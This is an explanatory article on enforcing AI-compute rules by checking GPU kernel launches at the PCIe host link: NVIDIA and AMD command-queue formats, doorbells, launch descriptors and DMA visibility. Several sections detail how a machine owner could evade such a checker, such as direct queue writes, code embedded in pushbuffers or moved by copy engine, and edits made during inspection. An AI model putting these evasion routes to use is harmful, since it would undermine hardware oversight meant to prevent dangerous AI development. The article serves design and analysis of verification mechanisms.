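# Checking GPU kernel launches at the host link by parsing command queues and DMA traffic

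## Why would anyone check GPU work at the host link?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor built to do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. It is in most respects a separate computer, with its own memory and instruction set. Developers train and run large AI models on GPUs and similar chips, together called accelerators. An accelerator normally waits for programs, data and commands from a host, which is an ordinary server with a central processing unit (CPU) and an operating system. The host link connects the two. Some AI governance researchers want to put another processor on the path into the accelerator to inspect what arrives and block whatever the rules do not allow.

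### How a host feeds a GPU

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, typically to multiply two matrices or add two vectors. It is unrelated to the operating-system kernel. A launch is one request to run a kernel with given arguments and a given number of threads, which are parallel copies of the program. Training a model is essentially a very long series of launches, and the CPU issues most of them.

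Application programmers usually call a framework such as PyTorch, which in turn calls the GPU driver. The driver has two parts. The user-mode driver is a library inside the application's own process that prepares the GPU kernel's machine code and writes the commands for the GPU. The kernel-mode driver runs inside the operating-system kernel, with that kernel's privileges. It allocates memory, fills in the GPU's address tables and creates command queues. Once the queues exist, the user-mode driver can submit ordinary launches without going back to the operating-system kernel. It writes commands into a buffer (the pushbuffer) and then notifies the GPU through a register (the doorbell).

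In most servers the host link is PCI Express (PCIe), though NVIDIA's Grace-based servers connect the CPU and GPU with the company's own NVLink-C2C. PCIe moves data in packets, and three kinds matter here. A write carries an address and the data to store there, and gets no reply. A read request carries an address and a length. A completion returns the requested data, with a tag that matches it to the read request. The completion does not repeat the full address, so an observer who missed the request cannot tell where the data came from.

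The CPU reaches the GPU through windows in the CPU's address space. At start-up, each PCIe device reports how much address space it needs. The host then reserves a range for each window and writes the range's starting address to the device's base address registers (BARs). Engineers also call the windows themselves BARs. When the CPU stores a value at an address inside a window, the hardware turns the store into a PCIe write to the device. A load becomes a read request, and the CPU waits for the completion. This method, called memory-mapped input/output (MMIO), suits small transfers such as notifications.

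Bulk transfers mostly use direct memory access (DMA), in which the device reads or writes memory without the CPU copying the data. To read host memory, the GPU sends read requests and the host returns the data in completions. A kernel sent to the GPU may therefore cross the link as a series of completions for the GPU's own requests, so inspecting it there requires following traffic in both directions.

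### The flexHEG proposal

The best-developed proposal for a gate on this path is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), whose background is arms control. States that agreed to limit dangerous AI development would want proof that the others were complying, and probably no third party exists that all of them would trust to inspect their data centres. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, also argues for prevention because penalties may be worth little if the violation has already led to a catastrophe. It therefore calls for an "accelerator interlock". For example, executable instructions would have to pass through a compliance processor before they could load into the main chip.

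The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a secure processor that sits between the accelerator and the rest of the world and can access the instructions and data passing in both directions. The accelerator would execute only instructions that this processor had marked as permitted. Ideally, the processor would also see snapshots of the accelerator's memory and its usage figures, but a GPU with a secret or very complicated design might misreport those. The fallback is to route everything that enters or leaves the accelerator through the secure processor. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably possible, at a cost that depends on details of the GPU's architecture.

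*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gave the fullest technical account the next year. The main parts of its design are a guarantee processor, which checks how the accelerator is being used, and a secure enclosure, which protects both chips from physical tampering. The guarantee processor is small and open-source, so outsiders can audit it. In the "interlock" version, it sits directly on the data path, where it could monitor or control everything that enters the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne list four places for it: on the accelerator's own die, on a small chip beside it, inside the accelerator's memory, or in a separate component that works as a relay or switch. A processor on the host link belongs to the last group.

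There are two practical reasons to check at the host link. First, a checker on PCIe has by far the least traffic to keep up with. For NVIDIA's H100, Petrie and Aarne give roughly 3 terabytes per second between the chip and its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink (the company's GPU-to-GPU connection) and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe. Second, a separate component could go into servers sooner than a mechanism built into the chip, and with less help from the chip's designer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to build the mechanism into the leading accelerators, and that a further 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before older chips stopped mattering for frontier work.

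FlexHEG leaves the rules open. They might cap the total arithmetic in a training run, require a licence, or insist on safety tests at set points. The simplest rule for a gate is an allowlist. Somebody approves a set of kernels and publishes a cryptographic hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. Signatures would serve the same purpose. For every launch, the checker finds the code that the launch refers to, hashes it, and blocks the launch if the hash is not on the list. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, a co-author of the interim report, describes much the same function, in which the separate processor blocks code that the compliance policy has not checked and signed off.

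Such a list controls which programs run but gives little information about their purpose, because the same matrix multiplication can serve a permitted model or a forbidden one. Petrie and Aarne point out that when work is spread over many chips, each accelerator viewed alone may seem to be doing standard matrix multiplications, so guarantees about the whole job depend on knowing how data moves between accelerators. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) similarly warns that an attacker could combine individually authorised operations to smuggle data out. An allowlist is better understood as a basis for enforcing other rules. If only approved kernels can run, a developer cannot avoid a rule built into those kernels or into the framework that calls them.

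### The owner as adversary

The same check would be much cheaper in the driver, which already handles every kernel before the GPU does. But the machine's owner has administrator rights over the operating system and can install a driver without the check. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel-mode driver modules, so the owner would not have to write them from scratch.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that uses a built-in key to sign a statement of what software has loaded. Petrie and Aarne point out that such a statement makes it harder to falsify a record of past work, but that the owner can still run other software with no guarantees in it. That may be enough for an auditor, but it does not block anything. Firmware, the code that runs on the device's internal controllers, is harder to replace because devices with Secure Boot accept only images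 that the manufacturer has signed. Even then, an attacker with physical access can sometimes get an unsigned image accepted by disturbing the supply voltage during the signature check.

How hard the owner will try to cheat depends on the setting. Under domestic regulation, Petrie and Aarne expect the owner to be a company that would cheat only if it could do so secretly, and would tell only a few trusted employees. Under a treaty, the owner may be a state, which could assign hundreds of specialists to cheat covertly, or thousands if it broke the agreement openly. According to Davidad, the owner must be able to rely on the device not to leak or alter data, and the governing authority must be able to rely on it to refuse forbidden computations whatever the owner does.

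A checker on the host link therefore has to treat every packet from the host as potentially hostile. It cannot rely on the driver to identify the kernel in a buffer. It also has to handle command sequences that NVIDIA's driver would never produce but the GPU would still execute.

The owner could also avoid the checks by moving the GPU to a server without the interposed processor, so the other half of the proposal is an enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion, for instance when a fine conductive mesh breaks, and permanently disables the accelerator by overvoltage, by blowing antifuses in the chip or by igniting a reactive material on it. Cryptographic modules have used similar enclosures for decades, but an accelerator gives off far more heat than these modules, up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200. Petrie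 and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

Putting the checker on a separate chip adds a supply-chain problem, because someone could divert accelerators before the checker is attached. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two cryptographically, so that the accelerator does not work without its particular secure processor. That requires changing the accelerator, which gives up some of the independence from the chip's designer that made a retrofit attractive.

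### Why a replaced network card would miss the launches

Petrie and Aarne favour a different retrofit. They propose replacing or reprogramming the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the others in its cluster. This is a sensible candidate because data centres already swap these cards for other makes, modern models have programmable processors and encryption hardware, and Amazon's Nitro system already uses its cards as a security boundary between customers. The card also carries the traffic between servers, where a large training run becomes visible as a single job.

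A replaced network card would not, by itself, see kernel launches from the host CPU, because it does not lie between the CPU and the GPU. In the NVIDIA servers that Petrie and Aarne describe, each board holds a Grace CPU, two Blackwell GPUs and the network cards. A launch goes from the CPU to a GPU on the same board and has no reason to pass through the network card. Inspecting programs as they arrive over the network would not be enough either, since the CPU can compile a kernel locally, and the machine code then never crosses the card.

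The card could read the GPU's memory by DMA, and Petrie and Aarne rely on this. In their plan, the CPU or the accelerator declares each operation to the card, and the card recomputes a sample of the results to catch false declarations. This could expose a false declaration after the operation has run, but it would not stop an unapproved kernel from running. Petrie and Aarne also caution that a sophisticated owner might fake PCIe reads that pass through several components, and that NVIDIA's current confidential-computing mode blocks such access by third-party devices. A guarantee processor in a spare PCIe slot would have the same limits, because PCIe connects devices point to point or through switches, so a device in one slot does not receive traffic meant for a device in another.

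The processor can block or allow kernel launches only if it sits on the host link, between the host and the GPU. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures the accelerator's power use at high resolution, which may reveal the type of workload. It does not parse commands and is far from being able to block launches.

### Designs and policy texts from 2026

Most work published in 2026 puts the check somewhere other than the host link. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes closest in its aim, since it calls for hardware that lets only authorised code execute. It places that function in the accelerator, which should be able to shut out the host without relying on host software, and it criticises NVIDIA's Blackwell for depending on a trusted environment in the CPU to verify code. *WADJET* (2026) deals with authorising whole jobs on FPGA systems-on-chip (processor cores and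 reprogrammable logic on one chip) rather than on a GPU connected to its host over PCIe.

Policy texts are less specific. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories, none of which is a gate on the host link. Four proposals include verification mechanisms outside the chip, and three include licences enforced by firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks flexHEG-based verification among four mechanisms that most deserve near-term research funding, and finds that the mechanisms more feasible today mainly provide monitoring or support administrative enforcement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expects to release its first design profile in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow.

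The most detailed rival design monitors the data centre's outer boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that hashes all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. The gateway exists only as a specification so far. The design does not check kernel launches, so a forbidden job could still run, but its results would be hard to get out unnoticed.

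This choice stems from a direct objection to the guarantee processor. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shares flexHEG's assumption that the owner is the adversary, but advises the field to give much lower priority to building processors that two rival states would both have to trust. Manufacturers can hide sabotage in a chip at a level that even electron microscopes hardly reveal, and three decades of work on electronics for nuclear inspections have produced mutual trust only in extremely simple chips. The alternative is to record everything and audit random samples, on the theory that a cheater who must stay hidden fails if caught even once.

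The objection is serious for treaties between great powers. It is weaker in domestic regulation, where a government may be satisfied with a chip that it alone trusts. The speed of the harm also matters. An audit within days may be soon enough to stop a training run that takes months, but a single dangerous job can finish before anyone takes a sample.

### Two claims about the interlock

The case for checking at the host link rests on two claims Petrie and Aarne make about the interlock. The first is that it would be the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. This is true in their drawing, where the enclosure has a single opening, but real accelerators have more. An H100 can receive data over NVLink as well as PCIe, and NVIDIA supports direct access to GPU memory by devices other than the CPU. In some cases, a kernel already on the GPU can start another. For an allowlist,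 it matters whether these routes can carry runnable code or launches, or only data.

The second claim is that the interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, with little need to understand or trust its internals. This is plausible for encrypting traffic or counting bytes, but deciding whether to admit a kernel launch requires more understanding and trust. The checker has to pick out the kernel and its launch from a stream of packets, in a command format that the GPU's maker defines and can change with each generation. It also has to be able to read the packets, and *EnclaveX* (2026) describes CPUs and GPUs that encrypt their PCIe traffic. For checks that parse kernels, Petrie and Aarne also require that the guarantee processor reliably see which instructions the accelerator receives, and that the accelerator be trustworthy enough to execute them as given.

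## How does a kernel launch get from a program to the GPU?

In CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for its GPUs, a launch is one line of source code. Bakita and Anderson's *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs* gives the example of a kernel that adds two lists of 2,000 numbers. The line names the kernel, specifies two blocks of 1,000 threads each (a block can hold at most 1,024), and passes four arguments: the addresses of the two input lists and the output list, and the lists' length.

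The user-mode driver translates that line into hardware commands for the GPU. NVIDIA keeps this part of the driver's source code secret, but the commands it produces are fairly well understood. NVIDIA has published manuals and header files that define much of the command format, and Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, captured the commands that a running driver sends.

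### What has to exist before the first launch

A program needs at least one channel, which is a command queue with its own saved state and GPU address space. Creating a channel takes a system call, which switches the CPU into the operating-system kernel. CUDA programs sort their work into streams, and operations within a stream run in order. Bakita and Anderson explain in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* that the driver maps these streams onto an equal or smaller number of channels.

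The commands go into the pushbuffer as a series of 32-bit words. The GPU finds them through a second structure, the GPFIFO, which is a ring of 8-byte entries that each hold the address and length of one pushbuffer segment. After the last slot, the driver starts again at the first. The index GP_PUT points just past the newest entry, and the index GP_GET points to the entry the GPU will process next.

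Most of a channel's state lies in privileged memory that the user-mode driver cannot access. NVIDIA's manual for its Volta generation describes an exception, a 512-byte area called USERD that the driver can access. GP_PUT is the only value there that the driver can usefully change, because the GPU ignores the driver's writes to the others.

Finally, the kernel-mode driver maps the doorbell register into the program's address space, so that the program can write to it directly.

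### Four writes and no system call

NVIDIA's manual for the doorbell registers gives the steps for submitting work:

1. Write the commands into the pushbuffer.
2. Write a GPFIFO entry that points to them.
3. Advance GP_PUT in USERD, which shows that the entry is ready.
4. Write the channel's identifier to the doorbell.

None of these steps is a system call, so the operating-system kernel does not run and is not notified of the launch. NVIDIA designed the path this way to avoid the delay of switching into the operating-system kernel for every launch. As a result, a check in the kernel-mode driver would miss ordinary launches, even if nobody had tampered with it, unless somebody first changed how submission works.

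If the doorbell write arrived before the new GP_PUT, the GPU might read the old index, find no work and move on. To prevent this, NVIDIA's *chanc36f.c* (2025), a file in the open-source Nouveau driver for Linux, first writes GP_PUT at byte 140 (0x8c in hexadecimal) of USERD. It then waits for the CPU's pending writes to drain, and reads a value back from USERD to make sure the new index has reached the GPU's memory. It writes to the doorbell only after this check. The offset agrees with the Volta manual, which puts GP_PUT in word 35 of USERD, where each word is 4 bytes.

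For older channel types, the same driver (NVIDIA, 2025) finishes submission by writing to GP_PUT, with no separate doorbell write. A checker that waits for a doorbell write before inspecting anything would need a different trigger on those GPUs.

The doorbell write is a 32-bit value that identifies the channel. It doesn't include an address, a length or a count of new entries. On the NVIDIA GPUs that Yan and colleagues describe, all channels share one doorbell register, so only the identifier in the written value distinguishes one channel's notification from another's.

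### What the GPU does after the doorbell

The doorbell write marks the channel as having work pending, but the GPU may not start on it at once. The GPU keeps a runlist, which lists groups of channels that take turns on an engine, and gets to the channel when its turn comes. The GPU's pushbuffer DMA engine (PBDMA) then reads GP_PUT from USERD and compares it with GP_GET. If the two are equal, there is no new work and the GPU moves on to the next channel. Otherwise the PBDMA fetches the new GPFIFO entries, reads the pushbuffer segments they point to, and passes the commands on.

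A doorbell write therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of work. The driver may have added several entries before ringing the doorbell. It may also add another afterwards, and if it advances GP_PUT before the PBDMA reads the index, the GPU will fetch that entry too.

Each command carries a subchannel number that selects which part of the GPU receives it. On the runlist for graphics and compute, subchannel 1 selects the compute engine, which runs kernels, and subchannel 4 selects a copy engine, which moves data. Subchannel 0 is for 3D graphics, subchannel 2 is for writing data embedded in the command stream to memory, and subchannel 3 is for 2D graphics. Commands on subchannels 5 to 7 go back to the driver, which handles them in software.

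The host also has to detect when the work is done. At the end of a sequence of commands, the driver adds a semaphore release, a command that makes the GPU write a chosen value to a chosen address. The engine executes its commands in order, so once the value appears, all the earlier commands have finished. The GPU can write a timestamp next to the value, and CUDA's timing functions rely on these timestamps.

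### A captured example, bit by bit

Yan and colleagues print part of a submission that they captured when a program asked CUDA to copy 64 MB. The new GPFIFO entry was 0x00003e0202600020. A reader can decode it by splitting it into two 32-bit halves, 0x02600020 (low) and 0x00003e02 (high), and applying the field positions in *clb06f.h*, a header file that NVIDIA published with its open kernel-mode driver.

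| Half | Bits | Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | Fetch | 0 | Fetch unconditionally |
| Low | 31–2 | Address, lower part | 0x02600020 | Start of the segment, lower 32 bits |
| High | 7–0 | Address, upper part | 0x02 | Start of the segment, upper 8 bits |
| High | 8 | Privilege | 0 | User |
| High | 9 | Level | 1 | "Subroutine" |
| High | 30–10 | Length | 15 | 15 words, or 60 bytes |
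| High | 31 | Sync | 0 | Proceed without waiting |

Joining the two parts of the address gives 0x202600020, the GPU virtual address where the 15 words of commands start. The GPU uses its page tables to translate virtual addresses to physical ones, so an observer cannot find the commands in physical memory from this address alone.

The "subroutine" bit is less important than its name suggests. envytools' *DMA submission to FIFOs on NV4*, a reverse-engineered description of older NVIDIA GPUs, lists the same bit as a flag for segments outside the driver's main buffer. On those GPUs, it affects a progress counter but not which commands run.

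In the capture, the GPFIFO began at 0x20021b000 and the new entry was at 0x20021b008, 8 bytes later. The entry therefore occupied the second slot, and GP_PUT must have been 2 when the driver rang the doorbell.

The first word of the segment was 0x20048100, a header that introduces a group of writes to an engine. NVIDIA calls each write a method. It consists of an address inside the engine and a 32-bit value, and the address selects an operation or setting. The Volta manual divides the header as follows.

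| Bits | Field | Binary value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31–29 | Opcode | 001 | Each write goes to the next address |
| 28–16 | Count | 0000000000100 | 4 writes |
| 15–13 | Subchannel | 100 | Subchannel 4, a copy engine |
| 12 | Reserved | 0 | None |
| 11–0 | Address | 000100000000 | 0x100 in words, 0x400 in bytes |

The address field counts 4-byte words, so 0x100 means byte offset 0x400. The header specifies four consecutive writes, at 0x400, 0x404, 0x408 and 0x40c. Other opcodes write every value to the same address, or pack one short value into the header itself.

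The next four words are the values. The first two are the upper and lower halves of the source address, 0x7fa820000000, and the other two give the destination address, 0x7fa80e000000. Nothing in a data word distinguishes it from a header, so the GPU treats these four as data only because the header before them had a count of four.

Another header, 0x20018106, specifies a single write at offset 0x418. Its value is 0x04000000, or 67,108,864 bytes, the 64 MB that the program requested. The last header in the printed part, 0x200180c0, is followed by the value 0x00000182, which is written to the LAUNCH_DMA register at offset 0x300. This write starts the copy. One of the options in the value selects a non-pipelined transfer, which, according to Mesa's *Hardware docs*, makes the copy wait for the previous one to finish.

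That accounts for nine of the 15 words. The other six probably hold the semaphore release that tells the host the copy is complete.

Yan and colleagues found that the driver uses a Linux program's own CPU addresses as the source and destination in the commands, because CUDA's unified memory keeps the CPU and GPU address spaces consistent. An outside observer gains little from seeing these addresses, since a different program can use the same address for different memory.

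In this capture, 36 bytes of commands describe the copy completely, and the 64 MB of data is somewhere else. With CUDA 13.0 on the researchers' machine, however, the driver put the data of any host-to-GPU copy smaller than 24 KiB directly into the pushbuffer, and the compute engine wrote it to its destination. The copy engine handled larger transfers. The driver probably used the compute engine for small copies because it started a transfer in about 24 nanoseconds, compared with about 500 for the copy engine. A checker may therefore find data as well as commands in the pushbuffer, and that data could include the machine code of a small kernel.

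### How the researchers captured complete submissions

Yan and colleagues stopped the driver at the doorbell write, because by then it had finished the other three writes. Reading the buffers at regular intervals would have missed some submissions and caught others half written.

They could do this because every program must map the doorbell register through the kernel-mode driver once, and that driver is open source. The researchers changed the driver's mapping function to set a hardware watchpoint on the doorbell whenever a program asked to map a range that included it. A hardware watchpoint is a CPU debugging feature that interrupts a program when it accesses a chosen address.

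The first version caught the writes but could not identify the channel each write was for. Reading the doorbell register back always returned zero, consistent with NVIDIA's manual, which lists it as write-only. The researchers therefore gave the program a page of ordinary host memory in place of the real register. The driver's write landed in this shadow page and triggered the watchpoint. The researchers' code read the channel identifier from the page, inspected the queue, and then wrote the identifier to the real doorbell so the GPU could continue.

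The inspection followed the submission backwards:

- The channel identifier led to the kernel-mode driver's own record of the channel, which gives the physical locations of USERD and the saved state.
- USERD supplied GP_PUT, and the saved state supplied the starting address of the GPFIFO.
- From these the code calculated the address of the newest entry (the starting address plus 8 bytes times GP_PUT minus one), and looked it up in the GPU page table.
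- The entry gave the address of the pushbuffer segment, which needed a second lookup before the code could read and parse the commands.

The test machine had one NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU of the Ampere generation, on a PCIe 4.0 link. The researchers captured traffic from two driver versions, 520.61.07 with CUDA 11.8 and 580.105.08 with CUDA 13.0. They argue that one GPU is enough to demonstrate the method, because the submission path stays the same across generations and only the header files need changing.

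Older documentation supports them on the outer format, which has changed slowly. envytools gives the same layout for the queue entries of NVIDIA's G80 (2006) and the same command headers for the GF100 (2010). The header file that correctly decodes the A40's queue entry defines a channel type from the Maxwell generation, two generations before Volta.

An interposed processor would also have to do roughly this, holding back the doorbell until it had finished its inspection. The researchers' task was easier because their code ran inside the operating-system kernel, where it could read the driver's records and all of host memory. The driver they observed also left the commands unchanged while it waited for the inspection to finish. A hostile program could use another CPU core to change them during that time.

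The same study shows that a program can write commands to the queue directly. To measure the speed of the GPU's transfers without CUDA's overhead, the researchers located the pushbuffer and the GPFIFO in the program's memory, wrote their own commands there and rang the doorbell, and the GPU carried out the commands. The owner of a machine could submit a kernel launch the same way, without calling any CUDA function that a software check might monitor.

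### How a kernel launch differs from a copy

A copy needs only a source, a destination, a length and a few options, which all fit in the command stream. A kernel launch needs much more information, and the driver puts most of it in a separate structure in memory called the launch descriptor. This structure appears in NVIDIA's headers as QMD (queue metadata), while Bakita and Anderson use TMD (task metadata).

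The descriptor contains the address of the kernel's machine code, the size of the grid (the number of blocks and the number of threads in each), and the address of a buffer that holds the arguments. For the list-adding kernel, the grid would be two blocks of 1,000 threads each, and the buffer would hold the three list addresses and the length. Other fields reserve resources such as on-chip memory.

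The commands in the pushbuffer then pass the descriptor's address to the compute engine and trigger the launch. An observer who reads only these commands can tell that a kernel is about to run, but not which one. To check the kernel's code against an allowlist, the observer has to follow one GPU virtual address from the pushbuffer to the descriptor and another from the descriptor to the code, translating each address.

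The CUDA library normally builds a new descriptor for each launch and uploads it to the GPU almost immediately. Bakita and Anderson used an undocumented CUDA debugging function to change descriptors before the upload. They wanted to divide a GPU between tasks, and had noticed two descriptor fields whose names suggested a way to switch off individual streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the groups of cores that execute blocks.

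The researchers tried this on a GTX 1060 with nine SMs, using two kernels that only occupied the GPU for a set time. By default, the first kernel spread over all nine SMs, and the second had to wait for the first kernel's initial blocks to finish. When they restricted one kernel to five SMs and the other to the remaining four, the second kernel started without waiting. The hardware had applied the altered descriptors, although no open-source software used these fields and the driver had not set them.

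The experiment also showed that a field's public name can be misleading about what the field does. On a Tesla P100, where SMs come in pairs, each bit controlled a pair, although the name refers to single SMs. Someone who writes a parser from NVIDIA's header files may therefore get a field's position right but its effect wrong. This mistake would matter far more for a field that affects which code runs than for one that only assigns cores.

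Descriptors have also changed more than the queue format around them. Bakita and Anderson found their fields in descriptor versions from 1.6 (Kepler) to 3.0 (Ampere). Mesa, an open-source project that maintains its own driver for NVIDIA GPUs, has had to follow these changes. When its developers added compute support for Ampere in *nvk*, they reported that the command that starts the kernel had changed along with the descriptor version. In *nvk,nak*, they moved descriptor construction into code that checks that every field has a value in every version they support. A checker that reads descriptors would need similar code for each version.

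Mesa's work shows that outsiders can build valid launches without NVIDIA's closed driver, but reading arbitrary launches is harder. Yan and colleagues could recover the names of the commands that the driver sends when it launches a CUDA graph, but many of the names are internal NVIDIA terms with no public explanation, so they did not try to interpret them individually.

### AMD's queues

AMD's compute software, ROCm, also lets programs write directly to a queue, but its launches are much easier to read. The queue is a ring of 64-byte packets in a format defined by an industry standard, the Heterogeneous System Architecture (HSA). A packet that launches a kernel contains, at fixed positions, the size of the grid, the size of each workgroup (AMD's equivalent of a block), and the addresses of a kernel object and the arguments. According to ROCm's description of its code format, a kernel can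 also receive the address of the packet that launched it.

So the packet combines information that NVIDIA splits between the command stream and the launch descriptor. A checker could read the kernel object's address at a fixed offset without first parsing variable-length commands. It would still have to follow that address, because the kernel object is only a small record used to locate the machine code. It would also have to recognise other kinds of packet, since HSA allows barriers and vendor-specific commands in the same queue.

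On Linux, AMD is extending direct submission from compute to the other engines of its GPUs. *User Mode Queues*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the design. A program makes a system call to create a queue, and the kernel-mode driver checks the addresses that the program supplies. The program then submits work without further system calls by writing packets, advancing a write pointer and ringing a doorbell, much as on an NVIDIA GPU.

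The doorbell is a less reliable signal in this design. If there are more queues than hardware slots, the GPU's firmware may miss a doorbell write for a queue that is not in a slot. Some firmware compensates by regularly reading the queues' write pointers, so a changed write pointer in memory can start work even if the firmware never detected a doorbell write. A checker that held back doorbell writes but let write pointer updates through could therefore fail to stop a launch.

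### Direct submission on Windows

Windows has traditionally passed GPU work through the operating-system kernel. Microsoft has been developing a direct path too, mainly for applications that submit many small pieces of work. According to its documentation, the feature is still under development in Windows 11 version 24H2, and drivers that support it must also keep the older path.

The design covers GPUs whose queues all share one doorbell and GPUs whose queues each have their own. In both cases, programs submit work without involving or notifying the kernel-mode driver. Microsoft provides a call that notifies the driver of new work, but advises using it only in specific, infrequent cases because a round trip for each submission would cancel the gain in speed. Programs in virtual machines should benefit especially, since they could submit work without sending a message to the host system.

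Windows keeps one means of control, which is to disconnect a doorbell by redirecting the program's doorbell address to a dummy page, similar to the shadow page of Yan and colleagues. The program's writes then no longer reach the GPU, and the program has to ask the operating system for a new connection. This stops a whole queue without inspecting its contents, and it works only as long as the machine's owner leaves the operating system unmodified.

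## Which parts of a launch can be seen on the link?

A device on the host link can access the packets that cross the link, but not memory. When the CPU writes to its own memory, nothing crosses the link until the GPU reads the result. When the GPU copies data within its own memory, nothing crosses the link. The visible parts of a launch therefore depend on where each buffer is.

On their A40, Yan and colleagues found the GPFIFO in GPU memory and the pushbuffer in host memory. With this placement, a device directly in front of the GPU would observe their 64 MB copy roughly as follows:

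1. The CPU writes 60 bytes of commands into the pushbuffer, and nothing appears on the link.
2. The CPU writes the 8-byte GPFIFO entry, which crosses as a PCIe write.
3. The CPU writes GP_PUT and then the doorbell. The doorbell write crosses the link, and so does the GP_PUT write if USERD is in GPU memory.
4. The GPU reads the GPFIFO entry locally, which is invisible. It then sends a read request for the pushbuffer segment, and the host returns the commands.
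5. The copy engine requests the 64 MB of data. PCIe allows at most 4,096 bytes per read request, so this takes at least 16,384 requests.
6. The GPU writes the semaphore value to host memory to signal that it has finished.

The commands cross the link only after the doorbell. To read them before it lets the doorbell through, a checker has to fetch them from host memory itself.

The table covers the other things a launch depends on, assuming the A40's buffer placement and no encryption. It draws partly on *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), which traced the data paths between CPU and GPU on an H100. In the table, a "completion signal" is the GPU's notice that work has finished, not a PCIe completion.

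| Item | Direction | Packet type |
|---|---|---|
| Pushbuffer contents | Host to GPU | Read completions |
| GPFIFO entries | Host to GPU | Writes |
| Doorbell | Host to GPU | 4-byte write |
| Kernel code | Host to GPU | Usually read completions; writes are possible |
| Arguments and launch descriptor | Host to GPU | Writes, or read completions if the driver leaves them in host memory |
| Page-table updates | Host to GPU | Read completions (as commands or table contents) or writes |
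| Completion signals | GPU to host | Writes |
| Control messages to the GPU's system processor | Host to GPU | Read completions |
| Replies from the system processor | GPU to host | Writes |
| Firmware images | Host to GPU | Read completions, after a start-up message sent as writes |

Kernel code usually crosses the link well before the launch, so a checker that starts monitoring at the launch will miss it. According to Gu and colleagues, the user-mode driver uses a copy engine to move the code into GPU memory while the program is setting up CUDA, and the launch descriptor later refers to it only by address.

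### Buffer placement is the driver's choice

The hardware does not require the A40's arrangement. For the channels it uses to manage unified memory, NVIDIA's open-source driver has separate location settings for the GPFIFO, GP_PUT and the pushbuffer. The allocation code for these channels accepts a pushbuffer in either host or GPU memory, except that confidential-computing mode requires the host setting.

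Nouveau, the independent open-source driver, instead puts commands and GPFIFO entries in one block of host memory. In the channel code by Skeggs (2012), which now also covers Ampere, the block holds 64 KiB for commands followed by an 8 KiB ring with room for 1,024 entries. The GPU must fetch both over the link, so both appear as read completions. From Volta on, USERD is in GPU memory, so GP_PUT still crosses as a write. An option moves the whole block to GPU memory.

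If the pushbuffer is in GPU memory, the CPU writes the commands there through one of the GPU's PCIe windows. This seems more convenient for a checker because the observer gets the commands before the doorbell, but the GPU then reads them locally, so the observer can't see what it fetches. The checker would have to keep its own copy of the buffer, update it with every write, and assume that nothing else changes the original.

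A copy engine or a running kernel can overwrite a buffer in GPU memory without sending any packets over the link. The owner could upload commands as ordinary data, have a copy engine move them into place, and then submit a GPFIFO entry that points to them. The link would carry the entry, GP_PUT and the doorbell, but no recognisable pushbuffer.

This trick could also work on a GPU whose driver normally keeps the pushbuffer in host memory, because a GPFIFO entry contains only an address and the owner can make it point elsewhere. A checker could require every pushbuffer segment to be in host memory, but it would then have to translate the address in each entry and reject any driver that puts pushbuffers in GPU memory for legitimate reasons. Yan and colleagues describe buffer placement as an open design question that researchers have largely neglected, so NVIDIA may well change its current placement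 to gain speed.

### How code can arrive as data

With CUDA 13.0 on the A40, the driver embeds the data for copies below 24 KiB in the pushbuffer and uses a copy engine for larger ones. Embedded data arrives in the same stream of read completions as the commands.

For a larger copy, the copy engine sends its own read requests, and the data comes back in separate completions from a different part of host memory. The observer has to match these completions to the requests, and the requests to the copy command, to find out where the data is going.

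The driver loads a kernel's machine code as data. It sends large kernels through the copy engine and embeds small ones among the commands in the pushbuffer, so a checker has to hash the copy engine's transfers and also read the pushbuffer to see the code of both.

The owner does not have to follow the 24 KiB threshold either. When Yan and colleagues wrote their own commands, they could choose either method for small transfers, and the compute engine accepted up to 31 KiB of embedded data at a time. At that size, the owner could send a 1 MiB kernel in 34 pieces, in any order. Embedded transfers levelled off at about 17.5 GiB per second, against 22 for the copy engine, so this would not be very slow.

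Code can also reach the GPU without a copy command. Gu and colleagues note that outside confidential-computing mode, an administrator on the host can read and change GPU memory through the PCIe windows. The machine code would cross the link as ordinary CPU writes. The owner can also rearrange the pieces inside GPU memory afterwards, so the link may never carry the complete kernel as one block. Hashing individual transfers is therefore not enough to enforce an allowlist.

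### Control messages, page tables and unknown registers

The GPU System Processor (GSP) is a small processor on the GPU that handles initialisation and manages resources. The kernel-mode driver communicates with it through two queues in host memory, one for commands and one for replies. The GSP reads commands and writes replies over the link.

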